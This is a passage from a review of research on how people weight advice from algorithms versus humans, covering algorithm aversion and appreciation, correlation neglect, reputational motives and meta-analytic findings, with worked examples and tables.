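| 40 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 18.7 | 20.0 |

Weighting advice with a distorted view of one's own ability is never the worst strategy in this comparison. Averaging does badly when the advice is poor, and choosing one source does badly when the advisor is somewhat better but the person doesn't realise it. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting beats averaging when the person and the advisor differ in ability and the person knows roughly by how much, while averaging is safer when the differences are small or hard to see. They also tested a mixed strategy, in which people average unless one source seems at least three times as accurate as the other, measured by squared error, in which case they choose that source. Weighting still did better in a wide range of situations.

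So discounting is reasonable if people judge their own accuracy roughly correctly. Someone who gives a weight of 0.3 to the algorithm with an error spread of 10 greatly overestimates their own accuracy. That weight would be ideal if the person's errors were about a third smaller than the algorithm's, but the person's errors are twice as large.

### Knowing something the algorithm doesn't

The formula gives one weight for a whole set of questions, but what a person can add varies from one question to the next. A forecaster may have nothing to add on most days and then know about a strike that the algorithm has no data on. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people handle this badly because they use "naïve advice weighting", which means they average their prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether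 or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a café manager predicts weekly sandwich sales by giving an algorithm's prediction a weight of 0.6 and their own guess a weight of 0.4. In an ordinary week, the algorithm predicts 100 and the manager guesses 80, so the manager settles on 92. The better prediction is 100, because the algorithm already accounts for everything the manager knows. The next week, a street festival will add about 50 sales, but the algorithm does not account for it and predicts 100 again. The manager's own guess rises to 130, and the same weights give 112. The best prediction is 150, the algorithm's 100 plus 50 for the festival. The manager relied on the algorithm too little in the first week and too much in the second.

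No compromise between the predictions of 100 and 130 could have produced 150. A manager who moved from 130 to 150 after seeing the algorithm's 100 would have a weight of advice of −0.67, or 0 after truncation, despite having used all of the advice.

In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%. In the second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This cut the error by 25%, because people could better tell when and how to depart from the algorithm. The third experiment steered people away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm's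 prediction, which cut the error by 34%. For the café manager, this would mean starting from 100 and asking only how much the festival will add.

Both remedies depend on people being right about what information the algorithm lacks. If the sales data already include past festivals, a manager who adds 50 for a festival counts it twice. Only workplace data can show whether adjustments like these raise profits.

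People do vary how much weight they give advice when they can see that the advisor has different information. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, asked people to estimate how many objects were in a jar, which they saw from one of five angles. The best angle depends on the objects, since upright cylinders are easy to count from above but a stack of flat discs is easier to count from the side. In a preliminary experiment, 200 people compared pairs of views and mostly preferred those that led to more accurate estimates, so they understood which views were informative.

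In the main experiment, 275 people made an estimate, then saw the advisor's estimate and an empty jar from the advisor's angle. The researchers told 200 of them that the advisor was human and 75 that it was an AI, although all the advice came from earlier human participants. People gave the advice more weight when the advisor had the better view. The average weight was 0.38 to 0.39 for the supposed humans and 0.46 to 0.49 for the supposed AI, depending on the shape of the objects. Both groups became more accurate but still gave the advice less weight than was ideal, even when the advisor clearly had the better view.

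The size of that shortfall is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues calculated the ideal weight for each answer from the true number of objects, which nobody could have known at the time. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn how much a better angle helped. The results may differ from those of the demand experiment because the difference in information was easier to see. Someone looking at two angles only has to decide which is better, while a forecaster has to work out which part of their own knowledge the algorithm lacks.

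### Counting the same evidence twice

Two sources that agree should be more convincing than one only if they rest on different evidence. Treating them as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect. Researchers have found it in financial decisions and among radiologists using AI.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, and the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor does, the second flag adds no information. The chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation believes it is 83.1%.

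Amin and colleagues built a model to find out when such double counting makes AI advice harmful. In the model, the world contains many small clues, and the person and the AI each have some of them. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each source is but wrongly treats the sources as independent.

The model measures accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the squared error spread. H is the person's precision, A is the AI's, and P is the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, such as how common a disease is. The person's expected squared error with the AI's advice is

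1/T + 2 × overlap × A/T², where T = P + H + A

The first part is the error the person would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap. Without advice the person's error is 1/(P + H), and the AI's own error is 1/(P + A). Comparing the three errors shows who should decide. The table compares them with P and H both set to 1, so the AI's precision is expressed as a multiple of the person's.

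| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the person already has less than half of the AI's evidence, advice always helps, even from a weak AI. When the person has more than half, a weak AI's advice makes them perform worse, because it mostly repeats evidence they already have. When the overlap is very high, a person with advice never does better than the better of the two working alone.

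Weak advice does fairly little harm in these examples. At worst, it raises the person's squared error by about 2% when the overlap is 67%, and by about 7% when it is 85%. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never be harmed, and handing the decision to the AI is sometimes the best arrangement in the model only because people don't do this.

Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided the AI keeps using the same kinds of information. On this view, a better model trained on the same records would pick up new and redundant clues in the same proportions as before, while a new sensor could change the overlap. They suggest training AI to predict what people miss. They leave measuring the overlap in real occupations to future work, so nobody can yet say which row of the table describes radiology or lending.

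Discounting can also protect people who neglect the correlation between their own estimate and the advice, but only when they are better informed than the advisor. In the earlier example where the person has all four clues and the advisor has one of them, the ideal weight on the advice is 0. A person who thinks the two estimates are independent will give the advice a weight of 0.2, which raises their error spread from 10 to 10.6. A habit of discounting would protect them from this. When the algorithm has all four clues and the person has one, the same mistake leads to a weight of 0.8 and an error spread of 10.6, compared with 10 for full adoption. A discounter who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 has an error spread of 15.7.

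### Protecting one's reputation

All of these models assume that people want the most accurate answer. But an employee may care more about whether their boss thinks they are skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows that such an employee can have a rational motive to override an algorithm that is better than they are.

In his model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. Half of workers are highly skilled and more accurate than the algorithm, and the other half are less skilled and less accurate. Workers know which type they are, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and eventually the outcome, and then judges how likely the worker is to be highly skilled. The worker wants that judgement to be as favourable as possible.

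The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgement and the others always followed the algorithm. This arrangement isn't stable, because overriding the algorithm would then prove that a worker was skilled, and everyone would want to do it. In the only stable outcome where forecasts still reveal something about skill, skilled workers always report their own view, while less skilled workers sometimes override the algorithm. They do so just often enough that overriding and following it are equally good for their reputation.

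The resulting loss can cancel out the benefit of having an algorithm. Weitzner works through a case in which less skilled workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and skilled workers 62%. When less skilled workers disagree with the algorithm, they follow it only about 1.5% of the time. Forecasts are then right 58.5% of the time on average, below both the 60% from the algorithm alone and the 61% the firm would get if everyone behaved efficiently. Without an algorithm, the problem disappears because workers can look skilled only by being right.

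A less accurate algorithm makes the problem worse, even if it is still more accurate than the less skilled workers. This is because overriding it is less likely to lead to a mistake, and skilled workers disagree with it more often, so an override looks more like a sign of skill. The firm could hide the algorithm's forecast from the manager, but the manager would then learn less about the worker, and the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output. If the firm asked for the worker's forecast before showing them the algorithm's, forecasts would be honest but less accurate.

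The model applies best to important decisions that are fairly rare, such as forecasting a firm's cash flow, because a manager who sees someone make hundreds of decisions will soon learn how good they are. It doesn't apply to a private investor who rejects automated advice when nobody is watching. Concern for reputation can also lead people to follow advice, as when a judge fears the repercussions of releasing a defendant against a recommendation.

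*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested whether being watched makes people follow AI less. It hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images with AI recommendations. They earned $10, and 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay, based partly on an evaluation by a human resources specialist. In one group the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy, while in another the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI.

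Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and 26.2% when their reliance was visible. Their accuracy was also lower when reliance was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and these workers were no better at judging when to switch.

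These results fit the idea that people resist AI to protect their reputation, though perhaps not for the exact reason in Weitzner's model. When workers chose which trait their public feedback would emphasise, the share who picked confidence in their own judgement, over skill or effort, more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal their AI use. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track record made no difference, although it should have left them with less to prove. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog found that people followed AI less when others could judge them for it, even when that judgement didn't affect their pay, so embarrassment seems to play a part as well as calculation.

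The workers were right to expect a penalty for using the AI. Almog had some of the workers he rehired rate others, and paid them based only on how accurate their eventual partner was. They still marked people down for using the AI, and three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. But the workers in the main experiment overreacted even to a penalty of that size. Per 100 images, they avoided about four switches, which would have lowered their ratings roughly as much as one and a half wrong answers, but made nearly three more mistakes.

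## Do people discount algorithms more than human advisors?

People usually discount an algorithm less than a human advisor when the human is an ordinary person and the task is to estimate a number. When the human is an expert, they tend to favour the expert. Researchers call giving more weight to the algorithm "algorithm appreciation" and giving more weight to the human "algorithm aversion", and they have found both in careful experiments. Both terms compare how people weight equivalent advice from the two sources, so they don't describe how much weight people give advice overall. Someone who moves 20% of the way toward a person's advice and 35% of the way toward an algorithm's shows appreciation, even though they discount both.

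### The same number under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, challenged the common view that people distrust algorithms. The researchers produced the advice by averaging many people's estimates. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully present the same number as either an algorithm's output or other people's opinion.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Later experiments used tasks that seemed less suited to calculation. Participants predicted where songwould rank on the Billboard Hot 100, or read a description of a stranger and predicted how much that stranger would enjoy a date with someone in a photo.

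| Task | Supposed human source | Weight if "algorithm" | Weight if "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting song ranks | 275 past participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 48 past participants | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a person's weight (students) | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In every row, people gave the algorithm's advice 0.12 to 0.16 more weight than human advice. Both groups saw the same advice, so its quality can't explain the gap. In the first experiment, people's confidence in their answer rose by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale after the algorithm's advice, compared with 4.5 after human advice. People who were better with numbers gave the algorithm more weight, but older participants relied on it as much as younger ones.

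Participants learned almost nothing about how the algorithm worked, so their response depended on what the word "algorithm" meant to them. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described equations or calculations and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Most people apparently had a roughly correct idea of what an algorithm is and thought well of algorithms.

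Experts on judgement expected the opposite. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the dating experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered them a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. People actually gave human advice about 0.11 less weight. Senior researchers' predictions were as inaccurate as those of graduate students.

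Logg and colleagues tested whether people favour an algorithm only when they have nothing to compare it with. They let 52 students choose whether another participant or an algorithm would advise them on the weight of a person in a photograph, and 39 chose the algorithm.

### One's own judgement and professional experience

Many earlier studies of algorithm aversion had people choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, which makes it hard to separate distrust of algorithms from people's usual preference for their own opinion. Logg and colleagues separated the two with a task in which 403 people had to estimate an American state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any data about the state, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus.

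In one group, 88% of participants chose the statistical model's estimate over another participant's, and in the other group, 66% chose it over their own. Both groups were equally confident in the model, but participants were more confident in themselves than in another participant. The drop therefore came from how highly people rated themselves. Most still chose the model, and they had some reason to, because the instructions described it as a sophisticated model built by experienced analysts.

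In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the American government. Everyone guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.30 typical of advice experiments.

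This resistance made the professionals less accurate. The professionals and the public forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the public did better when it came from an algorithm, because they used the advice. The experiment is weak evidence that expertise makes people averse to algorithms in particular, since the professionals discounted human advice too. The experiment also had only three forecasting questions, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

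### When the human advisor is an expert

An earlier experiment on share prices found the opposite of Logg's main result. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) gave two groups identical forecasts, each with a single price and a range. One group believed a human expert had made the forecasts, and the other believed a statistical method had. The forecasts attributed to the expert had more influence on people's own forecasts.

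The results may differ partly because Logg's participants compared an algorithm with people like themselves, while Önkal's compared a statistical method with an expert. In the meta-analysis of 346 advice effects, people gave an expert's advice about 0.11 more weight than an ordinary participant's. This difference is almost as large as the algorithm's advantage in Logg's experiments, so replacing the peer with an expert could remove most of that advantage. The two studies differed in their tasks and in how they described the algorithm, which may also have affected the results.

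Favouring the expert isn't necessarily a bias against formulas. Even when an expert and a formula give the same number, people may trust one more because they use the label to judge how accurate the source is likely to be. A person who believes that professional analysts forecast share prices better than a statistical method should give the analyst more weight. If that belief is wrong, the person is making the same mistake as someone who overrates one human advisor relative to another.

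### Harder tasks

People may also turn to algorithms when they doubt that other people can do the task. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tested this in three experiments, in which about 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. The advice came from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct.

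In the first experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's average on easy photographs, and the difference grew by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, where each person saw both kinds of advice, there was no reliable difference on easy photographs, but the algorithm's weight relative to the crowd's again rose by about 0.04 on hard ones. The increase was similar in the third experiment, so the effect is consistent but small. Difficulty mainly made people rely more on advice from any source, raising its weight by about 0.13 in the first experiment.

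Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people said the task was and how much weight they gave the advice. This may be because everyone in that experiment judged the same photograph, whereas Bogert and colleagues varied the difficulty themselves. Bogert and colleagues' participants also gave the algorithm more weight than the average of 5,000 guesses, which is a much stronger source of human advice than a single participant.

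In the third experiment, half the advice was twice the correct number. People gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and about 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. The larger drop for the algorithm is only just statistically significant, but it fits research on how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes.

### What the meta-analyses found

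Three meta-analyses have tried to settle the conflict by combining studies. Two of them report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by how much individuals' responses vary:

d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) / standard deviation

A positive d means appreciation and a negative d means aversion. In Logg's first experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and human advice a weight of 0.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.36, so d was 0.42. With the same standard deviation, a d of −0.21 would mean that people gave the algorithm about 0.08 less weight than a human.

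The figure of −0.21 comes from *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), which averaged 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 people. The average is reliable, but it predicts individual results poorly. The paper's results imply that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 (very strong aversion) to 0.78 (strong appreciation). The table gives some of the averages behind the overall figure.

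| What the studies compared | Average d |
|---|---|
| AI with a human expert | −0.27 |
| AI with a human non-expert | 0.01 |
| "Algorithm" with a human | −0.24 |
| "Robot" with a human | −0.83 |
| AI and humans in operations and management | −0.12 |
| AI and humans in healthcare | −0.19 |
| AI and humans in law and public safety | −0.45 |
| AI and humans, 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| AI and humans, 2020 onwards | −0.12 |

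The first two rows support the explanation for the conflict between Logg and Önkal. People respond less well to AI than to an expert, but on average they respond equally well to AI and to a non-expert. Since 81% of the effects involved an expert, the overall average mostly reflects the comparison with experts. If more of the effects had involved a non-expert, the average would have been closer to zero.

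Aversion also varied with how well the AI performed relative to the human. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.53 where the AI was worse, −0.23 where the two were equally good, and −0.11, not distinguishable from zero, where the AI was better. The aversion that remained when quality was equal is the best evidence in the meta-analysis that aversion involves more than doubts about accuracy, but this evidence is limited because more than 60% of the effects had no classification for performance.

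Aversion has weakened over time, especially in people's judgements of AI's competence, where the average since 2020 is 0.02. Their feelings about AI remain more negative. The newest article in the data dates from 2023, so the trend is weak evidence about people who have since used chatbots every day. Changes in what researchers chose to study may also explain some of the trend.

Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks in more realistic studies, but the separate comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was somewhat smaller when participants had money at stake or when researchers measured real behaviour, but neither difference was statistically significant. In field studies, which supplied only 21 of the 440 effects, aversion was slightly larger.

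*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people to look for a rule that predicts when people prefer AI to humans. Raters judged whether AI seems more capable than humans at each kind of task and whether the task needs a personal approach. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and the task didn't need a personal approach (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

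MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of a task that meets both conditions, so people tend to favour AI for it. Diagnosing skin cancer doesn't meet both, because patients want someone to consider their particular case, even though AI may be as good as a doctor. People can also see the same task differently, as when a recruiter may see screening CVs as impersonal while the applicants see it as very personal.

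People predictably favour AI where they think it is better. The second condition is more informative, because it implies that people will resist AI they consider superior if the task seems personal. The supplementary results support this. After Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers, the average d was −0.43 for tasks where AI seemed more capable but personalisation mattered, −0.47 where AI seemed less capable and personalisation didn't matter, and −0.36 where AI seemed less capable and personalisation mattered. On average, people were therefore averse to AI when either condition failed, and no more averse when both did.

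Qin and colleagues tested versions of a simpler theory, that people trust algorithms with logical tasks and humans with emotional ones, and found that none predicted appreciation of algorithms. For analytical tasks that didn't need personalisation, the average d was −0.20.

Their framework does not explain some results. Predicting whether Julia would enjoy dinner with a particular man seems to need a personal touch, yet Logg's participants gave the algorithm more weight. Even when a task meets both conditions, results vary enough across studies that a new one could easily find mild aversion. The framework is also based on comparisons between studies, which may differ in other ways.

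The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found much more aversion to robots than to algorithms, while Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots. Zehnle's figure comes from only 13 effects. Both meta-analyses also cover much more than advice. Qin's includes studies of robot service in restaurants, automated job interviews and news articles written by software, in which participants have no estimate to revise. A diner's dislike of a robot waiter counts toward the average "AI aversion" but doesn't measure how people weight a forecast.

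### Judging advice and acting on it

The third meta-analysis separates people who evaluate advice as bystanders from people who must decide whether to follow it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, but decision makers generally preferred human recommendations. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as those from humans, but were more likely to adopt one that a human recommended.

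This seems to contradict Logg's experiments, in which people had to act on the advice and still favoured the algorithm. The meta-analysis found that the preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance, which may explain the difference. Guessing a stranger's weight for a small chance of winning $10 is a remote decision in this sense, so judge-advisor experiments may overstate how readily people would accept an algorithm's advice about their own health.

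The other two meta-analyses show a less clear difference between attitudes and behaviour. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour, which fits the gap between bystanders and decision makers. Zehnle and colleagues found no reliable difference. Part of the problem is how responses are categorised, because Zehnle's data include 131 "behavioural" responses but only 67 effects from studies with a behavioural measure. The rest are presumably statements about what people would do.

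Both meta-analyses find that AI fares worse when the same people evaluate it alongside a human. In Zehnle's data, the average d was −0.38 in such studies and −0.19 when separate groups evaluated the AI and the human. Comparing the two directly may lead people to notice what the AI lacks, although most of Logg's students still picked the algorithm when they had to choose.

### Why stated preferences don't predict use

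People can prefer one advisor without giving its advice more weight. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events, offered them advice from different sources and asked which source they preferred. People preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. Participants in the second study liked a hybrid of the two best. None of these preferences affected how much the advice persuaded them.

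People responded mainly to the content of the advice, especially how far it was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was compared with them. This makes sense because people choosing an advisor haven't seen the advice yet and can judge only by the source. Once they see the advice, they can compare it with what they already think.

Preferences also seemed to have no effect on how people used advice when they chose their advisor instead of being assigned one. In two experiments in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people tended to pick hybrid advisors when these were available, but they revised their forecasts in the same way whichever source they had picked, and having the hybrid option didn't make them more accurate. Charging for advice made people ask for it more selectively and gain more accuracy when they did ask.

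Studies of advice weighting differ on whether the source matters. Logg and Bogert found clear effects of the label, and part of the difference may again come from the kind of human advisor used for comparison. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, describes three earlier studies that compared algorithmic and hybrid advice with advice from a human expert. People revised their forecasts only about half the time, whichever source they saw, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average. If an algorithm influences people as much as an expert does, it would probably influence them more than a peer would.

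The choice of measure can reverse a result. In earlier studies where people forecast from a set of clues, they preferred algorithms until they got feedback on accuracy, and then preferred humans. Studies where people forecast the next value in a series, such as monthly sales, found the opposite. But the clue studies asked people to choose between forecasts, while the series studies measured how far people moved toward advice. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) had people choose between forecasts of a series, and the difference between the two kinds of task disappeared.

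This could help explain Önkal's result, because share prices are a series and the experiment measured the influence of advice. But it doesn't work as a general explanation, because people favoured the algorithm in Logg's song experiment, which also showed them a series (the song's past chart positions), measured how far they moved toward the advice and gave no feedback. The two studies still differ in the human source, which was an expert in Önkal's and a group of ordinary participants in Logg's.

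The newest judge-advisor evidence favours appreciation. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce algorithm aversion with hybrid advice, but found no aversion. In two preregistered studies, they gave people identical advice under different labels, along with feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect. Earlier experiments had found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, so this feedback should have produced aversion. Participants still discounted the advice less if they believed it came at least partly from an algorithm, and they gave hybrid advice no more weight than purely algorithmic advice. This is consistent with the series studies that Harvey and De Baets reviewed, where people who received feedback moved further toward algorithmic advice.

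### More weight, but a larger shortfall

Experiments that present the same number as coming from either a person or an algorithm can show which source people favour, but in practice an algorithm often draws on far more information than any single advisor. Logg and colleagues ran a further experiment with 671 people to see whether the extra weight people gave an algorithm matched its extra information. Participants made a visual estimate and then received advice either from one person, chosen at random from a pool of 314, or from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314.

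If everyone in the pool was about as accurate as the participant, counting all opinions equally would mean giving one person's estimate a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's estimate, the average of all 314, a weight of 0.997, which would almost completely replace the participant's own answer. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, which were too low by 0.26 and 0.66.

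People therefore showed algorithm appreciation but still discounted the algorithm more than the person, relative to what each one's advice was worth. Some of this heavier discounting may have been reasonable caution, because participants knew that the algorithm used 314 people's estimates but couldn't tell from the description that it simply averaged them.

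## How do errors and experience change the weight people give an algorithm?

People often lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when they see both make mistakes, but they can regain it. Over many rounds, they come to favor whichever advisor has seemed right so far. This helps them only if the results they have seen are a good guide to the advisor's accuracy. Five or ten results are too few to judge by, and an advisor that is usually right can still lose people money. Experience therefore leads some people to abandon a good algorithm and others to keep paying for a useless one.

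### Watching a model make mistakes

Logg's participants mostly knew the algorithm only by its label. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch a statistical model make predictions before they decided whether to rely on it. In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and used data such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Before making ten paid predictions, they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. Each prediction that counted would earn $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

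The researchers varied what people saw before choosing between the model and themselves. One group watched the model predict 15 students' results and learned the right answers. A second group made 15 predictions of its own with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth chose without doing either. Studies 3a and 3b used the airline passenger task that Logg and colleagues later borrowed. In Study 4, people chose between the model and another participant.

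The model predicted more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' results, and 90 to 97% larger when they ranked states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who hadn't.

The table shows the size of the effect. The drops in the share of people choosing the model are estimated from the reported significance tests. They compare people who saw both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. Confidence is on a five-point scale.

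| Study | Fall in share choosing the model | Fall in confidence in the model after seeing it | Fall in confidence in the human after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students, model or self | About 40 points | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3a: passengers, model or self | About 13 points | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3b: the same, larger sample | About 15 points | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4: students, model or another person | About 23 points | 0.4 | 0.2 |

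Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although this difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

Some of the lost confidence in the model was justified. In Study 3b, people who hadn't seen the model perform expected it to get 30 of the 50 states' ranks exactly right. People who had seen it perform expected 15, and the true figure was 6. People also expected less of themselves after seeing their own results, about 8 correct ranks instead of 17, and the true figure was 2. On this measure, people learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's, but they remained too optimistic about both.

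After watching the model, people were about equally confident in it and in the human, and most people who felt that way made the mistake of choosing the human. A modest drop in confidence could therefore change the decision. The design magnifies the effect of such drops, because participants had to use all of the model's forecasts or none, and could not adjust them or give them partial weight. Someone who would have lowered the model's weight from 0.6 to 0.4 had to abandon it completely.

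People's confidence in themselves also affects whether they choose an algorithm. In Study 2, where all 206 participants saw both forecasters, some had a much easier target and could earn money for getting within 20 percentiles of the truth rather than within five. This group trusted the model as much as the others did but chose it less often, because the easier target made them more confident in themselves.

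Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose humans because they hope for a perfect answer. This didn't explain the results, because every group thought the model was more likely than the human to get an answer exactly right. Among people in Study 3b who thought this, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later developed a different explanation, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* They found that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error, so the first unit of error bothers them more than later ones. Suppose a model is off by 10 every time, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 25 otherwise. The model has the lower average error, 10 against 12.5. But if disappointment grows with the square root of the error, average disappointment is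 3.2 for the model and 2.5 for the person, so the person looks better. On this account, people don't object to algorithms as such, and would also prefer an erratic algorithm to a steady one. The explanation fits the 2015 studies less well, because participants in those studies already expected the model to be exactly right more often than a person.

Other experiments have measured how much people use each piece of advice instead of giving them an all-or-nothing choice. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not find that people generally used human advice more than automated advice, but after a piece of bad advice, people reduced their use of the automated advisor significantly more than their use of the human one. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human advisor, although they had no relationship with either. Gill, Gillenkirch and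 colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, cite a similar finding by Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, whose participants abandoned algorithmic financial forecasts faster than human ones after errors.

### Obvious mistakes and broken trust

People may avoid an algorithm more after an obvious error than after an equally large one that takes knowledge to notice. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments, presented in 2026, on "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes put participants off more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to see, both for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task. Participants were less inclined to avoid an algorithm that made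 blatant mistakes after the researchers had boosted the participants' own expertise.

In both of those tasks, people avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. The researchers also directly replicated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion and found that blatant mistakes probably contributed to its result. If so, part of the apparent aversion to algorithms is a general dislike of advisors who get easy things wrong. Algorithms may make more of these mistakes, as when a language model solves a hard problem and then miscounts the letters in a word. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the aversion this explains.

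People's reactions to an error also depend on who normally does the job. In two studies with 1,199 people, Tariq and Koehler (2025) described decisions in which either a human or an algorithm had made an error. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the human when they learned that humans conventionally made such decisions, but the difference was much smaller when they learned that algorithms did. The result suggests that the penalty for algorithmic errors could fade where algorithms become routine, although participants were judging errors in described decisions rather than revising their own estimates.

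Betrayal aversion may put people off human advisors but not algorithms. Economists use the term for a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, beyond the loss itself. An investor might accept a 10% chance of losing money through bad luck but refuse the same chance of losing it because an advisor cheats. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) built an experimental financial market where a human and an algorithmic advisor were equally likely to betray the client. Betrayal aversion made people less willing to delegate to the human, which lowered their earnings by 20%, but it had no effect on people who dealt with the algorithm. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) reports that betrayal aversion reduced use of the human expert by 16%.

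This finding is compatible with Prahl and Van Swol's. A wrong forecast shows only that an advisor is fallible, while betrayal involves bad faith, which people seem less inclined to see in software. Kormylo and colleagues also measured a fear that kept people from delegating, whereas Prahl and Van Swol measured how people reacted after advice had failed.

### How reputations form

Research on human advisors suggests that any good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight people gave advice in three studies and what they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed opinions of advisors quickly and revised them unevenly. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, note that people in these studies gave good advisors more weight just from watching them perform, but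 treated average and poor advisors about the same.

Losing trust faster than one gains it can be sensible. Suppose that good advisors are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, and that a new advisor is equally likely to be either. By Bayes' rule, one right answer raises the chance that this advisor is good from 50% to 60%, since poor advisors are often right as well:

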